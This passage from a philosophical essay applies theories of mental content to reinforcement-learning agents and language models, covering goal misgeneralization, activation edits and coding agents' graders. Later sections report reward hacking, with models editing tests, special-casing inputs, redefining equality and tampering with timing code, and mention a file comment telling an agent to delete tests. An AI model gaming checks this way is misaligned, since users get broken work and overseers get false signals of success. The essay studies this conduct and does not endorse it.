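Another maze experiment is closer to the frog's case because the competing features, color and shape, belonged to one object during training. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, which could be anywhere in the maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in the way.

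If the agent's state responded to the colour, then on Neander's theory it represented something yellow and was accurate about the gem. The consumer-based view is less helpful. The program rewarded contact with the goal object, whatever it looked like, so neither the colour nor the shape explains the reward. Both are like the redness of Millikan's coat. On this view, the agent's goal was to reach the goal object, which doesn't determine whether a yellow gem or a red line is the right replacement. Langosco and colleagues count choosing the gem as misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines.

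They also tested an agent that was rewarded for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. On the consumer-based view, collecting keys was a means to opening chests, just as going right was a means to reaching the coin. If we add to Neander's theory the rule that an agent aims for what it detects and approaches, the agent has both keys and chests as goals.

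Occasionally the agent tried to reach the pictures of the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. It could spend the rest of the episode doing this. Its state was accurate if it represented a pattern of pixels, but mistaken if it represented a key lying in the maze. The training history supports the second interpretation, because approaching a picture of a key had brought the agent a key only when the key was in the maze. The agent also probably had little experience of a full display, because there were too few keys in training for many to pile up unused.

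### A preference for one colour channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why the mouse had preferred the gem. They noticed that shrinking the image for the network made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so they built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and had pure colours. Their first 100 agents all trained on yellow lines and differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines a network's initial weights and its training levels.

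Most of these agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, as if shape now mattered more to them. A network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both red and green, so some agents probably learned to find the yellow line through the green grid and others through the red. Agents that relied on green could still detect a green line, while those that relied on red could detect only the gem.

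With plain black backgrounds, roughly half of a new set of 100 agents preferred the red line and half preferred the green line. The agents' preferences between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. In a further set of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

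On an informational theory, these agents' states have different contents, although both agents trained on the same task. A state that responds to the red grid represents high values of red, and one that responds to the green grid represents high values of green. On Schulte's account, pixels are also a strong candidate for the content, because the line looked the same whenever it helped an agent earn reward.

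On the consumer-based view, by contrast, all the agents that trained on the yellow line have the same goal, because their rewards depended on the same thing. This reverses the case of the two identical training runs, where networks with the same weights had different goals. So a consumer-based theorist can work out the goal once for a whole training set-up, while an informational theorist has to examine each network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek similarly warn that an explanation of behaviour may be true of one trained network and false after retraining with a different seed.

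### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a maze agent that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. Mini's team ran the agent in mazes with the cheese elsewhere and looked at the runs in which the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these 5,239 runs.

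A statistical model with three measures of distance predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to the cheese. The agent seemed to go for cheese that looked close. One possible reason is that in training, heading for the corner got the agent most of the way, and it needed to see exactly where the cheese was only near the end.

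About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels out of 128 that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations, and in these 11 the activations were high at the position corresponding to the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with ones from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. So the channels affected the agent's moves mainly, but not only, through the cheese position they encoded.

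The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to a high value. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went toward the corresponding place in the maze. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, they measured how readily the agent took the path to each chosen square by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it. The result was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese. The edits worked less well the farther the square was from the path to the top right corner.

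On Neander's view, the 11 channels plausibly represent cheese as being at a certain place. If so, the edited activation misrepresents cheese as being where there is none. This holds even when that place is the lower left, where the cheese never was in training, as long as we assign functions to general dispositions rather than to particular past responses.

The consumer-based view also makes cheese the content of these channels, since going where they indicated helped only if the cheese was there. It has more trouble explaining the pull toward the corner. If a separate state steers the agent there, by Millikan's rule that state describes the cheese as in the top right. An agent in a maze with cheese in the lower left would therefore have two descriptions of the same cheese, one true and one false. It is simpler to say that one state describes where the cheese is, the other describes where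 the corner is, and both direct the agent to the cheese. This supports combining Neander's account of descriptions with Millikan's account of directives.

Some evidence suggests that a separate state concerns the corner. The researchers compared the network's activations in a maze with those in an altered version whose top right corner was higher up. Adding the difference to the activations made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. This shows that an activation pattern can push the agent toward the corner, but not that the agent normally depends on that pattern to get there.

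Mini and colleagues call the cheese-tracking channels "goal representations", but editing them doesn't show that the agent's goal has changed. The edits may have changed where the agent took the cheese to be, and not what it was trying to reach. Similarly, if we made a frog's visual system register a fly on the left, the frog would snap to the left and would still want food. Another of their results fits this reading. They subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese while the agent was in the maze. The agent became less likely to go for the cheese, and in many cases it acted as it would have if it had not seen the cheese.

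Millikan could answer that this is a false choice for a reactive agent. If the channels are pushmi-pullyu representations, a high activation both describes cheese at a place and directs the agent there, so an edit changes both the description and the direction. To separate them, we would need an agent that sometimes seeks cheese and sometimes avoids it, and whose cheese-tracking channels work the same way in both cases.

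### Plans for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. A box against a wall or in a corner can be impossible to retrieve, so it helps to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent called DRC, whose *recurrent* network carries activations over from one step to the next. Nobody had programmed it to plan. Using probes, the researchers found activations that predicted the long-term effects of the agent's actions. They intervened on these activations and confirmed that the plans influenced the agent's behavior. The plans emerged in training at about the same time as the agent became able to benefit from extra computation.

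Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a recurrent Sokoban network and described how it constructs such plans. Certain channels, which they call path channels, store the moves the agent is going to make. The network's weights extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that a different path can take over.

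These states fit Millikan's account better than Neander's. A future move cannot have caused the activation that stands for it, so the move doesn't meet Neander's condition for sensory-perceptual content, though she doesn't claim that the condition covers plans. Dretske's notion of indication doesn't require causation, but it does require a perfect correlation, which fails here because the network erases some of its planned moves. For Millikan, a path activation is a directive whose function is to guide the agent to make the move. It can have this function even if the network erases it before the agent acts, just as a desire can remain unfulfilled.

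The Sokoban agents come closer than the maze agent to having an inner state for what they are pursuing, because the network works backwards from the targets to find a route. Its inner states register where the targets are in a given level. But the task is always to get boxes onto targets, so the agents don't need a state that registers this as the task. That part of the goal could remain implicit in the weights that start paths at boxes and targets, as it could in CoinRun.

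Knowing that a plan exists and guides behaviour also doesn't settle whether the plan is directed at the targets or at something that accompanied them. To test this, researchers could draw the target markings on squares where a box earns nothing and leave the real targets unmarked. If the agent's plan led to the marked squares, that would show that the plan is controlled by the markings rather than by the places that earn reward. On the consumer-based view, the goal would still be to get boxes onto the real targets.

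### What the weights leave out

On the consumer-based view, no test of a finished network can settle what its goal is. The agents from the two identical training runs would give the same results in every such test, although they have different goals on this view.

A complete log of the images, actions and rewards would not help tell those two agents apart either, because it would be the same for both. The researcher would need the code that determined when each agent was rewarded. Knowing how the level generator placed the coin would explain why the two conditions always occurred together, but not which of them triggered the reward.

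When features sometimes occurred separately in training, a log of that training can be enough to tell which of them the goal is about. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world, where it gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point for each collision with a monster. Shields earned no points but protected it from monsters. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. This behaviour suggests that it had come to value shields. But a log would show that it had gained points from apples and never from a shield itself. On the consumer-based view, its goal is therefore to get apples and avoid collisions, and collecting shields is only a means.

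Informational theories also need training records, but for a different purpose. Tests of the finished network can show that a unit responds to both walls and crates, but not that training contained only walls. A sample of the training levels would show this. To find out whether the response to walls helped the agent, researchers could remove it at an early *checkpoint* (a copy of the weights saved during training) and see whether the agent earned less reward. If it did not, the response may be left over from the random initial weights and have no function.

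A finished network keeps some traces of how it was trained. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained versions of a language model on maths problems, with feedback on one random *token* (a word or part of a word) in each text, on ten, or on all of them. A classifier trained to distinguish the activations of models with sparse and dense feedback could also rank models trained on a different set of problems by how sparse their feedback had been. The result is preliminary, and the method can recover only facts about training that affected the weights, so it can't show which of two coinciding conditions triggered the reward.

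## Language-model agents trained in several stages

The CoinRun and maze agents each learned from a single source of reward. Most current agents are language models, which learn from several kinds of feedback in turn. A language model fits the definition of a policy network, since it takes in the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. But because it is trained in several stages, it is harder to say which history gives its states their functions.

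### From predicting text to earning reward

Training starts with *pre-training*. The network receives part of a text from a large collection and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. As in supervised learning, the feedback always supplies the right answer.

Reinforcement comes later in training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which response people will prefer. Its score then serves as the reward signal. For programming, developers can instead use an automated check, such as tests that the code has to pass. Reward models and automated checks are both *graders*.

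Butlin denies that a model with only pre-training is an agent, because in training its outputs never affected its later inputs. They do so only when people use the model to write long texts, as each new token then becomes part of the input. He also considers *beam search*, in which a translation program compares several whole sentences before it outputs one. The program looks ahead only to find the most probable sentence, not to influence its later inputs.

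Reinforcement learning removes Butlin's obstacle, because the model produces its own tokens during this training, each token affects the input for the next, and the reward depends on the whole response. By his criterion, a language model can become an agent at this stage, even if it acquired most of its abilities earlier.

Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the two stages also create different standards of success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. "Warsaw" would still be the most probable answer to a question about the capital. A pre-trained model that gave this answer would succeed at its task of producing probable text, but a model whose task was to answer correctly would fail. Williams thinks human feedback can create the task of answering correctly,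 because raters reject false answers for being false. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) likewise hold in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that learning can give a network's states functions that concern the world.

However, the scores used to change the weights come from a reward model rather than directly from the raters, and a reward model may give a high score to a well-written falsehood. Williams points out that pre-training is not sensitive to whether a probable continuation is false. By the same reasoning, reinforcement is not sensitive to errors that do not lower the reward model's score, so truth explains the updates only to the extent that the scores depended on it.

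Pre-training may produce states about the world too. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict text, since some grasp of physics helps predict the words of a physics textbook. Williams agrees that this is possible but adds that a model might instead rely directly on which words tend to occur together. Either way, these would be descriptive contents, since a model that represents gravity to predict a textbook does not have a goal about gravity.

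### Whether the latest stage counts most

Biologists face a similar question about traits that natural selection first favoured for one effect and later kept for another. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly. In *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994), Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has maintained it recently. On this view, the wings of a flightless bird no longer have the function of flight, even though flight explains why its ancestors had wings.

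Paul Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, proposed that "recently" should cover a period long enough for the trait to have shrunk noticeably if it had stopped contributing to fitness. Useless traits shrink because mutations damage them and selection no longer removes the mutants.

Weights do not mutate, so a weight that reinforcement doesn't change can keep its value indefinitely. The nearest counterpart to mutation is *weight decay*, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Suppose each pre-training update shrinks every weight by 0.003%. After 100,000 updates, a weight that nothing had reinforced would shrink to about 5% of its original size. Reinforcement usually involves fewer and smaller updates. If each one shrinks the weights by 0.0001% and there are 10,000 of them, an unused weight keeps 99% of its size.

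With these invented but realistic figures, the reinforcement stage is too short by Griffiths's measure for a mechanism to lose a function merely because that stage doesn't support it. For example, a mechanism that pre-training shaped to match brackets in program code would keep that function even if reinforcement never rewarded bracket matching.

Some reinforcement methods also actively preserve what pre-training produced. Instead of the grader's score R alone, they maximise

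R − β · log(π(y | o) / π₀(y | o))

where π(y | o) is the probability that the model now gives to the response y after the prompt o, and π₀(y | o) is the probability it gave before reinforcement began. If β is 0.1 and the grader gives 1 for a good response, a good response that has become 1,000 times more probable incurs a penalty of 0.69 and is worth only 0.31. Similarity to the earlier model is then one of the things that reinforcement favours.

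It is therefore better to assign functions to each part of the network separately than to treat one training stage as the source of them all. Pre-training often matters more on Neander's informational theory, because it largely shapes what a language model responds to, while reinforcement usually matters more for the content of a goal on Millikan's consumer-based theory. Dretske's account involves both stages, because pre-training could produce a state that indicates something and reinforcement could then recruit it to control actions.

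### A coding agent and its tests

In an invented example, an agent receives a description of a fault in a program, edits the program's files and submits the result. The grader runs tests, each comparing the program's output for one input with the expected output. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The designers want correct code, meaning code that does what the description asks for every input. The verdicts on this example follow from the theories' definitions.

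The intended goal is correct code, the rewarded condition is that the tests pass, and the grader's approval is the reward signal. In CoinRun, the wall was easy to exclude on the consumer-based view because it made no difference to the reward once the agent was moving right. Correct code is a stronger candidate than the wall because it causes the tests to pass.

Suppose the grader always uses the same ten tests for a given fault. Code that gave the right output for those ten inputs and nonsense for all others would have earned the same reward. Correctness on the other inputs therefore did not contribute to the reward, so on Millikan's account the agent's goal is to pass the tests. This holds even if all the code it wrote in training was correct.

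The verdict changes if the grader draws new inputs every time. Code that fails on a share q of all inputs passes k randomly chosen tests with probability

(1 − q)^k

Code that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes all 20 tests about 36% of the time, and code that is wrong on 1% passes about 82% of the time. Correctness on any input could now affect the reward, so correctness explains the agent's successes better than any list of tests. The agent's goal is then to write correct code, although training puts little pressure on it to avoid very rare errors.

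As with the imagined glitch in CoinRun, the grader's approval becomes the goal when the rewarded episodes have nothing else in common. The agent might learn to make the grader record a success by ending the test program before any test has run. Or the grader might be a reward model that gives high scores for working code, but also for confident comments and long explanations.

| What explains most of the rewarded episodes | Goal on the consumer-based view |
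|---|---|
| The code was correct, and the grader checked it on new inputs | correct code |
| The code gave the right outputs on a fixed set of tests | passing tests |
| The agent got high scores in several unrelated ways, including tampering | the grader's approval |

The word "most" in the table creates a difficulty. If tampering accounted for 49% of the rewards in one training run and 51% in another, the two agents could behave almost identically and still have different goals. One could instead say that an agent has several goals, each weighted by its share of the rewards, but then it would be less clear when the agent has failed.

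### Whose purposes count

What the designers wanted plays no part in these verdicts unless it affected the reward. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, leave open whether it should. Their main example is an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which gives a bank customer named Lucie a credit score of 550. They ask what makes this output a judgement that Lucie is a high risk, and suggest that part of the answer is its function of guiding action. They then list three purposes that could determine the function:

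- **The designers' intentions.** The function of the coding agent's states would be to help produce correct code, whatever the tests rewarded.
- **The system's own "survival", or some equivalent of it.** This is closest to the consumer-based view, if we take survival to mean the persistence of the agent's dispositions in training.
- **The purpose of people and the AI as a combined system.** For a team of programmers that uses the agent, this might be to deliver working software.

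Cappelen and Dever propose to prefer whichever of these purposes would give people who interpret the system the most knowledge. They do not choose one, and they say that the answer is far from obvious.

Appealing to the designers' intentions faces Shea's objection that intentions already have content. But designers can also influence an agent's functions by selecting between versions of it. For example, they might save 20 checkpoints, have experienced programmers review the code each one writes, and release only the best checkpoint. The reviewers' judgement then helps explain why that version is in use and the others are not. Because this process eliminates actual variants, it avoids the objection that gradient descent selects nothing. With only 20 candidates, though, it explains far fewer of the agent's dispositions than millions of graded attempts do.

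### What the informational view needs to know

To apply Neander's theory, we would have to find the states that steer the agent and learn what training shaped them to respond to. Suppose one state makes the agent stop editing and submit its work. It might respond to a line in the output reporting that all tests have passed, or to a match between the code and the description. To find out which, researchers could print the line after a test had failed. If the agent submitted its work anyway, that would suggest the state responds to the line.

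Correct code can, in principle, be the content of such a state. The agent's input includes both the description and the code, so it contains evidence of whether the code is correct. The corridor network's input, by contrast, included only the wall's side and not the coin. The reward signal is less likely to be the content, because the grader usually scores the work after the agent's last action, so no state in that episode can have responded to the score. A state could still respond to something that predicts the score, such as the text of the grading program if the agent can open it.

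Williams proposes an experiment to test which of two rival contents a language model's activations represent. The relations between the activations for countries and capitals match both geography and how often the words occur together. These sometimes differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra". Researchers could adjust the activations to fit either the geography or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

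Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a partial test, which Williams discusses. They pushed two models' activations away from the values that matched a city's real location, and the models became much worse at identifying which country the city was in. Williams objects that both models were only pre-trained, so their success should depend on how probable their answers were, not on whether they were true. Chen and colleagues also did not test the word statistics as an alternative.

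Williams's theory bases content on structural correspondence, but the same method would help an informational theorist with the coding agent. Researchers could separately alter the states that track correctness and those that track test results, and measure how much reward the agent loses in each case.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ran a decoupled test that separates writing correct code from passing the tests. They took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In one version, they altered the expected output of a single test. Code that follows the description cannot pass, so every pass shows that the agent's code did not follow it.

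In this version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on tasks based on real software faults. Models edited the test files, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, or changed when two values count as equal so that a comparison would succeed. How often they did so depended on the prompt's wording and their access to the tests.

This suggests that when tests and description conflict, such agents often follow the tests. But a test is also evidence of what the user wants, so a programmer who finds that one disagrees with the description may reasonably conclude that the description is out of date. That could justify changing the program's behavior, but it wouldn't justify redefining equality.

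The experiment does not distinguish passing the tests from getting the grader's approval. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides better evidence for this distinction in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR found that OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, compared with 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a set of mostly software tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, it sometimes interfered with the timing instead. A program that only appears fast gets the grader's approval without meeting the condition the grader was supposed to measure.

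METR also asked o3 ten times whether one such solution fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no each time. Some state in the network therefore probably carried information about the difference between what the user wanted and what would score well. This case resembles that of the CoinRun agent whose coin detector had little influence on where it went. On Neander's theory, a state can represent the user's intention accurately while other states determine what the agent does.

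On the consumer-based view, o3's goal depends on what earned reward in training, so we cannot identify it from this behaviour alone. If tampering had often earned reward, the grader's approval is a good candidate. If tampering had rarely or never earned reward, the goal may have been a faster program, which o3 failed to produce, as a male hoverfly fails when he chases a bird. To decide between these, we would need to know how o3's graders worked and what they had rewarded.

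### Goals that arrive in a prompt

A coding agent's task, unlike the CoinRun agent's, changes with each prompt, so the agent's behaviour has to depend on some state that registers the current task. That state is a plausible vehicle for a goal. But if a user asks the agent to make a program accept two-digit years without changing the format of its log files, and no one has ever given it that combination of instructions before, training cannot have selected a state for pursuing that goal.

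We also can't work out the content by combining the behaviours that training strengthened for each part. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) illustrates this with a rat that wants a large piece of cheese. In one situation it also wants a small blue piece on the way, and in another a small pink one. If we average its two routes, the rat walks straight to the large cheese and may miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then find a route.

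Millikan's notion of derived functions could give the combination content. If reinforcement rewarded a model for carrying out many different instructions, its mechanism for handling prompts could have the general function of bringing about whatever the instruction describes. A state that this mechanism forms in response to a new instruction would then derive its more specific function from that instruction, much as a chameleon's colour derives its function from the background.

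This explanation works only if it describes the general function correctly. If automated tests alone determined the reward, the mechanism's function may instead be to pass the tests that usually accompany an instruction of that kind. The new instruction would then give the agent the goal of passing such tests, even if the user had no tests. The agent would have the goal the user stated only if the reward had depended on the instruction itself, for example because raters read it and checked whether the model had followed it.

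Neander can reply that her theory of sensory-perceptual representations was never meant to explain such cases. Simple states could get their contents from response functions, and complex states could get theirs from the simple ones and how they combine. Abel and Ho compare this to a sentence such as "Rex chased the neighbor's cat", whose meaning depends on its words and their arrangement. The reply is reasonable, but a theory of combination would then have to explain much of a complex state's content. In a language model, it isn't obvious which activations are the simple parts or what counts as arranging them.

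A theory of combination would also not explain why the agent adopts an instruction as its goal. While reading a program's files, a coding agent may find a comment with an instruction to delete all the tests. It could represent this instruction as accurately as the user's and still ignore it. Cappelen and Dever discuss a similar gap for statements. According to the philosopher Scott Soames, someone who imagines an object as red ascribes redness to it without committing to its being red.

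The consumer-based view can explain the difference by appealing to the rest of the network's function in responding to each state. If training rewarded the model for acting on users' instructions and not on comments in files, only the state that registers the user's instruction is a directive to the agent. The comment is just part of what the agent found in the file.

An agent can thus have one goal from its prompt and another implicit in its weights. These goals could conflict when Zhong and colleagues gave agents tests that contradicted the description. If an agent had a derived goal of following the description and a longer-standing goal of passing tests, redefining equality would have let it pass the tests but not follow the description.
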